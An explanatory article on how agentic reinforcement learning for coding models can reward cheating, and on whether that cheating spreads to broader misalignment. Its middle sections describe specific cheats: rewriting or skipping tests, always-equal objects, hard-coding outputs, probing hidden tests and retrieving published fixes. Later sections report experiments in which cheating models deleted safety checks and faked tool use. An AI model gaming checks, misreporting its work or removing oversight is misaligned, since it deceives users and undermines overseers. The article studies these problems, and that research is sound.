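# Alignment of AI coding models given extra agentic reinforcement learning

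## What a coding variant is and what it means to assess its alignment

A coding variant is a general-purpose language model that its developer has trained further on software tasks and offers mainly for writing and repairing code. The best documented examples are OpenAI's Codex models. People use them as agents. A programmer describes a bug or a missing feature, and the model reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and delivers a finished change minutes or hours later. Nobody watches most of this work as it happens. Alignment is the degree to which a model's behavior matches what its developers and users intend, which includes whether it reports its work honestly and stays within the limits its user set.

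Developers usually publish their safety testing of a general model in a document called a system card. For codex-1 and GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI instead published an addendum, a shorter document that relies on the system card of the underlying general model. This is a reasonable way to save work if the further training doesn't change how the model behaves, but it is risky otherwise.

### From general model to coding variant

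Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, including source code. The resulting network can continue almost any text, and it will continue a scam letter as readily as a recipe. It is not yet an assistant.

General post-training turns it into one. The developer shows the model examples of good answers and shifts it toward the answers that people prefer. For the models that OpenAI calls reasoning models there is also reinforcement learning: the model attempts many problems, something scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), this is how its models learn to produce a long internal chain of thought before they answer, and that reasoning in turn helps them follow the company's safety policies.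 The finished general model is the base release. (Engineers also say "base model" for the network straight out of pretraining, which is a much rawer thing.)

A coding variant then undergoes further training through agentic reinforcement learning, in which the model uses tools over many steps and receives a reward based on the outcome. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout, and the program or model that scores it is the grader. OpenAI (2025) trained codex-1, the first model in the current line, on real-world coding tasks in a variety of environments. The company wanted the model to write code that resembled human style, follow instructions closely, and run the tests repeatedly until they passed. The last goal deserves particular attention because a model can make a test pass without fixing the program.

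This round of training normally adjusts the same weights that produce the model's conversation, caution and honesty, rather than adding a separate coding module. No one can tell from the weights which of those habits an update has changed. A coding variant is also more than the base release plus coding practice. For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) lists specialized safety training against harmful tasks and against prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read. The extra training could therefore improve some dispositions while damaging others.

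### The Codex line and what became of it

"Codex" is the name of both a product and a series of models. The product is a coding agent that runs in the cloud, in a terminal or in a code editor. The table below lists the main models OpenAI built to power it, and the last row shows the general model that took over their work.

| Model | Date | Base release, as OpenAI stated it |
|---|---|---|
| codex-1 | May 16, 2025 | OpenAI o3 |
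| GPT-5-Codex | September 2025 | GPT-5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 19, 2025 | "an update to our foundational reasoning model" |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 18, 2025 | GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | No single base; combines strengths of GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | Not a coding variant; a general model with GPT-5.3-Codex's coding capabilities |

Only three of the five Codex models have a base release that an outsider could name with confidence. The name GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggests GPT-5.1, but OpenAI's *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025) mentions only an updated reasoning model that had already been trained on agentic tasks in software, mathematics and research. It is unclear whether that was the GPT-5.1 that customers were using. In the series' plainest statement of restricted purpose, the same announcement recommended Codex models only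 for agentic coding, in Codex or similar environments, and contrasted them with the general-purpose GPT-5.1. OpenAI also reported that it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in compaction, in which the model summarizes its earlier work so that it can continue past the limit of its context window, and had seen it work on single tasks for more than 24 hours.

GPT-5.3-Codex is even harder to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as combining one predecessor's coding performance with another's reasoning and professional knowledge. There was no general reasoning model called GPT-5.3 to compare it with, and OpenAI later compared GPT-5.4 mainly with GPT-5.2 Thinking. By then, "coding model" had also become a loose description. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) advertised the model for the full range of professional work on a computer. On GDPval, a test of office work across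 44 occupations, it matched or beat human professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, the same as the general GPT-5.2.

OpenAI ended the separate coding line a month later with GPT-5.4. *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes it as OpenAI's first mainline reasoning model to incorporate the coding capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, and gives a simpler choice of models within Codex as one reason for the version number. In April 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, as confirming that OpenAI had unified Codex and the main model from GPT-5.4 on, "so there's no separate coding line anymore," and that there would be no GPT-5.5-Codex (Willison, 2026). Later releases fit this account. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, presents the same two general models for office work, for Codex and for outside developers. GitHub's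 *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026) presents them as options for agentic coding in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant.

GPT-5.3-Codex is still in commercial use in December 2026, although its line has ended. OpenAI will shut it down for developers on April 1, 2027, and recommends the general GPT-6 Sol in its place. GitHub (2026) promised business customers a full year of access, through February 4, 2027, so that they could put a stable model through their own security and safety reviews. Its users therefore include some of the companies whose reviews take longest. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Models* also listed a faster, text-only version, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, as a research preview.

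OpenAI has merged the two lines, but how it did so is less clear. Its statements concern products and capabilities, and the training section of the GPT-5.4 card describes reinforcement learning for reasoning only in general terms, without mentioning software tasks. General models probably now receive the kind of agentic coding training that used to produce a separate variant. If so, a developer that tests the general model is also testing the model that programmers use. However, outsiders will find it harder to tell what the coding training did, because they no longer have a public version without it for comparison. Models with the same name may also differ between products. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, the GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex differs slightly from the version in ChatGPT's chat mode.

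### Capability, refusal and disposition

A system card can contain dozens of pages of test results but little about alignment, because much of the testing covers other things.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. SWE-Bench Pro, for example, sets software engineering problems taken from real projects and checks whether the model's changes work. OpenAI reported scores of 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 56.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some capability tests serve safety directly. Under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. This classification concerns what an attacker could do with the model and doesn't show how the model tends to behave during routine work in someone's repository.

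A refusal test checks whether the model produces content its developer disallows. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI assembled difficult conversations modeled on real use, in categories such as self-harm and illicit behavior, and measured how often the model's responses contained no disallowed content. The danger in these tests generally comes from the request, and the model passes by declining or answering safely.

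Disposition tests measure what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise, and they don't require asking it to do anything bad. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a disposition test based on an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model gets a hacking task that is hard or impossible to complete within the authorized scope, and the test records whether it goes after targets outside that scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the commercial product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did. The two models scored 72.7% and 74.1% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, so a customer comparing only their coding scores would have seen almost no difference between them.

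An alignment assessment of a coding variant tests its dispositions, such as whether it tends to deceive, sabotage or break rules. Dispositions are not always easy to distinguish from skill. For example, OpenAI also tests whether its models avoid destroying a user's work during long tasks. A model that deletes the wrong files may have lost track of which changes were its own, which is a lack of skill, or it may have continued without checking, which is closer to a disposition. Disposition tests are also harder to build than capability tests, because the tester has to construct a situation in which misbehaving would be useful to the model, and a model that recognizes the situation as a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

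### Reward hacking and emergent misalignment

Reward hacking is getting a high score from the grader without doing what the task was meant to require. A model asked to repair a function might rewrite the test to always pass, or write code that recognizes the test's inputs and returns the expected outputs. If the grader doesn't detect this, training reinforces the behavior. The most direct concern is that the trained model will cheat on coding tasks.

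The damage might also spread beyond code. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior. The term comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, a February 2025 paper by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues. They trained OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The broad misbehavior did not appear in a comparison run with the same insecure code, where the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. This suggests that the code itself mattered less than what writing it for an unsuspecting person implied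 about the assistant.

Their result makes it reasonable to ask whether coding training could change behavior unrelated to coding, but it is weak evidence that any commercial coding variant has this problem. The researchers trained the model to imitate deliberately bad examples, whereas a developer rewards a model for outcomes and is trying to get good code. Separate experiments are needed to determine whether cheating that a model discovers for itself under reinforcement learning has the same effect.

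### How much of the evidence carries over

If a developer has evidence that the base release behaves well, some of it presumably still holds after the extra training. The variant starts from the base release's weights, and a model that has learned not to lie to users does not forget this merely because it practices debugging. But how much of the evidence still holds depends heavily on assumptions, and a small calculation shows where they enter.

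Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent trials in which the base release could deceive the user, and sees no deception. The developer can then be about 95% confident that the true rate of deception in similar situations is below 0.3%, using the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. For the coding variant, the limit is 0.3% plus any increase caused by the additional training, and the 1,000 trials don't show how large that increase could be. Limiting it requires either new trials on the variant or good reasons to think that this kind of training changes little.

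A coding variant differs from its base release in the situations it faces as well as in its weights. The base release's honesty in short conversations does not establish how it behaves twenty hours into a refactoring job, after several context compactions and with a test that will not pass. A developer could therefore repeat all the original trials on the variant, get the same clean results, and still learn little about its behavior on the work customers will give it.

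Outsiders have limited time to measure the difference themselves, because OpenAI will shut down o3 and GPT-5, the base releases of the first two models in the Codex line, on December 11, 2026.

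## How coding reinforcement learning works and how it comes to reward cheating

The score a model earns during agentic reinforcement learning is only a proxy for the quality of its work. When a model can score well without doing good work, training can reward cheating, even if nobody intends it.

OpenAI has described its version of this training only in outline. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have published much more detail, including accounts of training runs that went wrong.

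### One training step

A task starts from a repository, the files and recorded history of a software project. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that developers usually build tasks by searching public projects for problems that someone has already fixed. They rewind the project to the commit (a saved snapshot) before the fix and give the model the issue, a written description of the problem. They then grade the model's code with two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and should keep passing, so they catch damage to features that worked.

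Developers can also create tasks. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes about 800,000 tasks that the team made by planting bugs in working code.

In each training step, the developer picks a batch of tasks and starts several rollouts of each one. Every rollout runs in its own sandbox, an isolated copy of the project. The model writes a command, the sandbox runs it, and the output goes back to the model, which writes the next command. The model can read files, edit them and run programs this way for hundreds of turns. Its choices are partly random, so rollouts of the same task diverge. When a rollout ends, the grader runs its tests on whatever the model left in the sandbox and returns a reward.

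A widely used family of methods then compares each rollout with the others on the same task. If rollout i earned reward rᵢ, its group-relative advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The optimizer raises the probability of what the model wrote in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. The change is larger when the advantage is further from zero. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Usually, a single advantage applies to everything the model wrote in a rollout. If a model reads the code carefully for fifty turns, concludes in its reasoning that it can't find the bug, and then edits the test, a high score reinforces all of those steps, including the reasoning that led to the edit.

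Two devices can restrain the optimizer. Clipping removes the incentive to move a rollout's probability beyond a set ratio in a single update, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty limits the total. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the penalty makes distance from the starting model costly:

objective = expected reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

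Here β sets the strength of the penalty. A small calculation suggests that the penalty is a poor safeguard against learned cheating. Suppose the starting model cheats on some task once in 1,000 rollouts and never solves it honestly. A model that shifts to always cheating on that task earns a reward of 1 and diverges from the starting model by at least ln(1,000), or about 6.9 units. With β at 0.01, the penalty is about 0.07, far smaller than the reward. The penalty outweighs the reward only when β exceeds roughly 0.14, and at that strength it would equally suppress an honest solution that the model finds once in 1,000 tries. The usual version also measures divergence only on text from training rollouts, so it doesn't directly limit how the model changes in ordinary conversation.

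### A published example of the reward

Some training runs omit the KL penalty altogether. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) describe one such run in unusual detail. They work at Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks, so they have some interest in the result. They started from Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight coding model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and trained it further using only reinforcement learning on 1,700 expert-built tasks. In 1,000 of these, the model had to change a real repository. In the other 700, it had to produce a particular deliverable in a working computer environment.

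For a repository task the reward is

R = target checks passed / total target checks, if every pass-to-pass test still passes; otherwise R = 0

A rollout that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25. One that satisfies all 12 but breaks a single existing feature scores zero, so the model can't earn reward for new behavior if it breaks old behavior. The 700 terminal tasks have no pass-to-pass tests, which check that existing features still work, and their reward is the fraction of checks passed.

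The partial credit addresses a weakness of the group-relative method, which learns nothing when every rollout in a group gets the same reward. With an all-or-nothing reward and eight rollouts per task, this happens in 43% of groups for a task the model solves 10% of the time, and in 66% for a task it solves 5% of the time. Partial credit lets the optimizer rank the failed rollouts.

Mehta and colleagues also hid the tests of the requested behavior, so the model had no visible answers to copy into its code. The run took 108 steps, each with 16 tasks and eight rollouts per task. They left the model's original weights unchanged and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that modifies the model's existing layers.

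They then tested the model on six coding benchmarks that share no tasks with the training data.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixes to issues in real projects | 60.1% | 64.8% | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | New features in existing projects | 31.0% | 43.4% | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 67.4% | 82.0% | 0.028 |
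| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder and longer command-line tasks | 1.4% | 12.1% | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems, built over hours | 5.0% | 25.0% | 0.089 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the training had made no difference. Three of the six p-values are above the conventional 0.05 threshold, and the large gain on SWE-Marathon comes from solving five tasks out of 20 instead of one. Two of the "before" scores come from a public leaderboard, and every other score comes from a single run. In the team's own run, the model before this training scored only 26.5% on DeepSWE, and the gain over that score has a p-value of 0.008. The evidence is much stronger when the independent sets of tasks are pooled, which gives a p-value below 0.001 for the improvement. The improvement also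 appears on the benchmarks released after Surge had collected its training data, and in two harnesses (the software around a model that supplies its tools and instructions) that training never used.

Mehta and colleagues attribute the gains to "a way of finishing work" more than to new knowledge. Before training, the model had mostly failed by small margins, and its median failed run on DeepSWE still passed 86% of the target tests. In one case it removed the visual jumps from a website's pages partly by deleting two components that the specification said to keep. After training, the model listed what had to stay before it edited anything. The team read only tasks that the trained model newly solved, which biased the comparison in its favor, but the explanation fits the spread of the gains.

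They didn't measure cheating or any behavior outside coding, but their result matters for alignment because a modest amount of training changed working habits across new tasks and tools. There's no obvious reason a bad habit that earned the same reward would stay confined to the tasks where the model learned it.

### How a single cheat outweighs seven honest failures

A less carefully designed grader might run the test files exactly as the model leaves them. For example, the model might attempt a difficult task in eight rollouts. In seven, it works honestly but fails, and receives a reward of 0. In the eighth, it rewrites the tests so that they pass, and receives a reward of 1.

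The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The cheat's advantage is therefore (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65. Each honest failure has an advantage of −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38. The update makes the cheat considerably more likely and the seven honest attempts slightly less likely. A correct honest fix in place of the cheat would have received the same +2.65.

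Training reinforces each cheating rollout most strongly when cheating is rare. If four of the eight rollouts cheat and the others fail, each cheating rollout gets an advantage of only +1. If all eight cheat, every advantage is zero, so training neither strengthens nor discourages the cheat. The cheat also gains no advantage when the task is easy enough for the other seven rollouts to solve honestly, because all eight then earn a reward of 1.

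So the pressure to cheat is greatest on tasks that the model can barely solve or can't solve at all. Developers look for tasks near the limit of the model's ability, because it learns the most from them. The Qwen team, for instance, estimates how often the model passes each task and drops those that are too easy, along with noisy failures. But a task that the model passes only by cheating can have the same pass rate as one that is hard but solvable, so it can survive the filter.

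Partial credit helps somewhat, but only when the honest scores vary. If all seven honest rollouts score 0.86 and the cheat scores 1, the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the smaller gap. If the honest scores are 0.3, 0.4 and so on up to 0.9, the cheat's advantage drops to about +1.53 and the best honest attempt gets +1.09.

The cheat also has to occur before training can reinforce it, but this is a weak safeguard at current scales. A model that cheats once in 1,000 rollouts would cheat about 14 times during the 13,824 rollouts of Mehta and colleagues' run, and about 25 times in each step of *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a much larger run by Xiaomi.

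### The main kinds of cheat

The most direct kind of reward cheating is tampering with the grading. A model can alter, delete or skip tests, replace the checking function with one that always approves, or end the program early with a code that signals success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) also found models returning an object whose equality check passes for any value a test compares it with. Restoring the original tests before scoring undoes changes to the test files, but it doesn't stop this last trick, which is in the submitted code.

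A model can also cheat without changing the tests by hard-coding their expected outputs, which produces a program that fails on everything else. In a more elaborate version, the program counts how many times a test has called a function and changes its answer accordingly. Hiding the tests makes this much harder, although a capable model may look for them. When the evaluation group METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model built exploits into intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness.

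The remaining common cheat is to fetch the published fix. Most repository tasks have one because someone already repaired the original project. A carelessly prepared sandbox may still contain the project's later history. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in early training runs retrieved fixes from this history or copied a finished implementation from elsewhere in the sandbox. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, describes a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B in uncleaned sandboxes.

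Removing the obvious leaks may not be enough to prevent cheating. The Qwen team removed the standard ones before training its software engineering model, but later in the run the model found new routes, reconnecting the project to its public copy or downloading the history again. The team could not cut off network access because models need it for legitimate work such as installing packages, so it added a rule that blocks commands combining a link to the repository with a download tool. Manual inspection of rollouts afterward found effectively no remaining cheating. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* associates the new methods with the model's growing capability, which suggests that a sandbox that is secure for an early version of a model can leak for a later one.

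Gui tested whether finished models still look for published fixes where none exist. The test used 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, in a sandbox with no network access or later history. Nearly all of the nine models looked for fixes anyway, some by searching the entire file system for a newer copy of the source code. The attempts clustered on the harder tasks. The exception, Claude Opus 4.8, had only one flagged action, in a task about the build system, where looking through installed packages is part of the job. Gui tested no OpenAI models because they were incompatible with the harness.

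Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. The test can't establish that, since Gui couldn't see how the developers trained the models. But the Qwen and *Maco-RL* accounts describe models learning this way during training, which makes the explanation quite plausible.

Researchers disagree, though, about what counts as cheating here. Looking up how someone else solved a problem is normal engineering, and a customer might be glad of it. Gui treats browsing the full project history with a routine command as honest work, whereas Xiaomi counted the same command as a sign of cheating by Qwen3-32B. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to settle the matter by making clear, through the assignment's wording and context, that the model should do the work itself. In their software tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked for the existing fix on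 68% of tasks, Kimi K3 on 53%, Muse Spark 1.3 on 50%, Grok 4.7 on 15%, Claude Fable 5.1 on 10% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 5%. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never did. These zeros cover only this kind of cheating, and GPT-6 Sol's average over all ten categories of the benchmark, most of them unrelated to software, was 72%.

### Measuring cheating with impossible tasks

Most of these measurements require someone to judge whether a given action was a cheat. ImpossibleBench avoids this by giving models tasks that no honest solution can pass. Zhong and colleagues took two existing coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short, self-contained problems) and SWE-bench (issues in real projects), and had a model change the tests to contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong value. For example, the description implies that f(2) is 4, but the test requires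 5. In the "conflicting" version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5. For SWE-bench, they checked that the original correct fix fails the altered tests and discarded the cases where it passed. The tested model's pass rate is therefore its cheating rate, and the ideal score is zero.

For the main results, models had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test looked wrong. In 2025, GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems.

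Small changes in the set-up greatly affected how often models cheated. On conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. For o3, the model codex-1 is based on, the same change lowered the rate from above 85% to 33%. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating on the SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero but also reduced honest performance somewhat. Making the tests read-only stopped models from tampering with them but left the other ways of cheating available. Giving models an explicit way to flag a broken task and quit lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

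Those models are now old, but *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the LiveCodeBench half of the test on three current Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Claude Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8%) and the small Claude Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7%). All the cheating occurred on one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43%. None of the three passed a conflicting task, perhaps because no fixed answer can satisfy two tests that require different values for the same input. Ghosh used a different harness and let the models modify tests, so the figures are not comparable with those for GPT-5. They also exclude the SWE-bench half, where cheating was far more common in 2025 and the tasks most resemble a coding variant's everyday work.

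Phan and colleagues object that a model given an obviously contradictory test may treat the task as broken, repair the test and say so openly, which ImpossibleBench would count as cheating. This is a fair objection to the loose instructions, but it has less force against the strict ones, which tell the model to stop. Few customers write such careful warnings, however, so the cheating rate in ordinary use may well be higher than the rate under the strict instructions. An ImpossibleBench score is probably best read as the cheating rate under one particular set of instructions. It works well for comparing two models in the same set-up, such as a coding variant and its base release.

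UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured how often five models broke the rules of its cybersecurity exercises. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4, the general model that took over from the Codex line, had the highest rate, breaking the rules in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%). Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8%. When UK AISI questioned the models afterward, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some of them may have misunderstood the rules, so it's hard to say how often they knowingly broke them.

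### Cheating that starts before reinforcement learning

A model may learn to cheat before reinforcement learning begins. Developers commonly first use supervised training to teach the model to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied what happens when a few of those solutions involve cheating.

The task is a small arithmetic puzzle set up as a coding task. One file contains some numbers, a target, and a blank for an expression that uses each number once to reach the target. A second file checks the answer. The model can write to both files. During training it earns a reward whenever the check passes, and the researchers separately record whether the expression solves the original puzzle. They can identify cheating without judging the model's intent, because any rollout that passes the check without solving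 the puzzle counts as a cheat.

The worked solutions came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated unprompted when it couldn't find an answer. Keeping every solution that passed the check, as is common practice, left 15,599 examples, of which about 1.2% (fewer than 200) were cheats.

Without this supervised round, only two of eight small open-weight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and the other six got better at the puzzle. With it, several of those six began reinforcement learning with cheating rates near zero but were exploiting the check within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended with cheating rates above 96%. Some models stopped using correct methods they had already mastered. A developer who tested these models just before reinforcement learning would have seen almost no cheating, and the base release's safety evidence stops at that same point.

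Not every model was susceptible. Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. One of those, Llama 3.2 3B, seems to have been trained on too few cheats, because its cheating rate climbed to around 80% when the researchers raised the share of cheats to 5% of a smaller training set. They suggest that model size, architecture and earlier training may explain the differences between models, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these factors.

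The examples influenced how the models cheated as well as how much. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, nearly always disabled the check. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered cheating on its own, changed the target number to one it could reach.

The cheating also carried over to other programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding exercises, the researchers showed the models a few of the tests and had another model judge which passing solutions were cheats. The share of cheats rose from 4% before this training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These models had learned to disable or rewrite a puzzle, but on HumanEval they hard-coded the visible answers, so they had learned something broader than a single trick, though these results don't show whether cheating also changes behavior outside coding. The judge agreed only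 moderately to substantially with human labels, so the percentages are approximate, but the increase is too large for judging errors to explain.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, its best result in any condition. The few bad examples had therefore caused the cheating. Forbidding tampering in the training instructions also suppressed cheating, but under the stricter wording the model stopped solving puzzles altogether.

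The experiment used models of at most 8 billion parameters, a one-turn task and a check that the model could freely overwrite, so its percentages are weak evidence about a commercial coding variant. However, the way the cheats got into training is realistic. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, an earlier Qwen coding model wrote the long worked examples. The filters that the Qwen team lists for them remove failed tasks, malformed commands and unfinished attempts, but not cheats that pass their tests.

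## Experiments in which cheating on code spread to other behaviour

In Khalifa and colleagues' models, cheating spread only a short way, from an arithmetic puzzle to ordinary programming exercises. To learn whether cheating also changes what a model does when there are no tests to pass, researchers need two copies of a model that had the same coding training, except that only one could get away with cheating, and OpenAI had such a pair in 2025.

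### Two copies of o3-mini

An appendix to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes two copies of a model from the family of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Both were trained on the same programming tasks through reinforcement learning. One copy's grader missed changes to the unit tests, and by the end of training that copy cheated about 80% of the time. The other copy had a stricter grader and, at the same step of training, almost never tried to cheat. The first copy discovered its cheats during training, as a commercial model might, and the second is a control that shows the effects of the same training without those cheats.

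Both copies took a broad misalignment test of 44 questions, most of them unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. An answer counts as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. Both copies scored 0%. From this test alone, a developer would have concluded that the cheating did no damage outside programming.

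The 44 questions don't test whether a model misleads people without intending harm, so the team added three narrower tests. In the tool deception test, the model is given questions that require tools it can't use, and the team checks whether it confidently answers anyway. Chowdhury and colleagues had noticed this behavior in a prerelease version of o3, the model codex-1 was built on, and suspected that reward hacking was partly the cause. In the oversight sabotage test, the model is given something to optimize and can do better by removing a safety mechanism. For example, it can make the software it runs in more efficient by deleting safety checks. The last test counts the answers the model invents when asked about events after its training data ends.

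The table shows the results, along with those for two copies of GPT-4o that learned from written examples instead of reinforcement learning.

| Test | o3-mini, cheating | o3-mini, honest | GPT-4o, cheating | GPT-4o, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool deception | 27.1% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 6.6% |
| Oversight sabotage | 32.8% | 10.4% | 45.7% | 22.9% |
| Invented facts | 65.8% | 63.4% | 8.3% | 4.3% |

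The copy of o3-mini that cheated removed oversight about three times as often as the honest copy, and answered without the necessary tools about one and a half times as often. But both copies made up answers roughly two-thirds of the time, so the choice of grader seems to have had little effect on this.

As training went on, tool deception and oversight sabotage became more common in the copy that cheated and less common in the copy that didn't, so part of the gap between them comes from the honest copy's improvement. A developer who had tested only their shared starting point would have underestimated these behaviours in the cheating copy and overestimated them in the honest one. At least in this case, coding practice under a good grader made a model somewhat more honest.

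How far the bad behavior spread is debatable. The gap between the two models was widest, at 22.4 percentage points, for deleting a safety check to improve an efficiency score, which is similar to altering a test to improve a grade. The gap was 9.8 points for tool deception, which is less like anything the weak grader rewarded. The comparison also seems to rest on a single training run for each grader. One of the two models cheated in four out of five rollouts, which a developer who read a few transcripts would presumably notice. A commercial variant that cheats on a few percent of its tasks might show much less spread to other behavior.

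### Learning to cheat from examples

In the parallel GPT-4o experiment, one copy of the model was trained to imitate 6,000 synthetic coding answers that modified tests, skipped them or hard-coded their results. The other was trained to imitate answers that did not try to cheat. On a coding test designed to elicit cheating, the first copy tried to cheat 12.4% of the time and the second never did.

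The cheating GPT-4o did worse than its counterpart on all three of the narrower tests, including the one for invented facts. It cheated far less often than o3-mini, but its gap in oversight sabotage was about as large, at 22.8 points. The two cheating rates come from different tests and models, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, a low rate of cheating after training is not strong evidence that the rest of a model's behavior is sound.

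The result was different for a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, a version OpenAI uses internally that never had safety training. It gave misaligned answers to 7% of the broad questions before the training on cheating examples, and up to three times as many afterwards. But the bad answers were mostly of the same kinds as before, and training on some harmless human-written data had a similar effect. Training on cheating may have amplified an existing fault, as other further training also would.

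*School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), tested whether harmless cheating could have similar effects. They trained models to imitate an assistant that games its scoring in toy conversations, many of them unrelated to computers. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that the models went on to cheat on unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones and ones where the cheating was more blatant. They add that some of the models, but not all, also became misaligned in ways unrelated to cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov's own experiment found almost no spread beyond cheating.

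So the spread doesn't depend on anything specific to code. It is less clear why some of Taylor and colleagues' models became broadly misaligned when OpenAI's safety-trained GPT-4o did not. The training examples differed, and OpenAI deliberately used stricter grading rules than the original emergent misalignment paper, which might have hidden a mild effect. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to imitate written examples of cheating rather than using reinforcement learning, so their result bears most directly on the supervised round before reinforcement learning.

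### What changes inside the model

OpenAI proposes that bad training data strengthens a bad character that the model can already play. The evidence comes mainly from models that learned to give bad advice, so it is unclear how much of it applies to models that cheat.

Wang and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o either on insecure code or on wrong answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment. For instance, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. They then looked for what these models had in common internally.

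For each fragment of text that a language model processes, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite those numbers as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Nearly all the strengths are zero at any moment, which makes the active features possible to interpret. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o had about 2.1 million features. The team built it from activations in the model's middle layer as the model processed pretraining data, on the theory that the relevant concepts form early.

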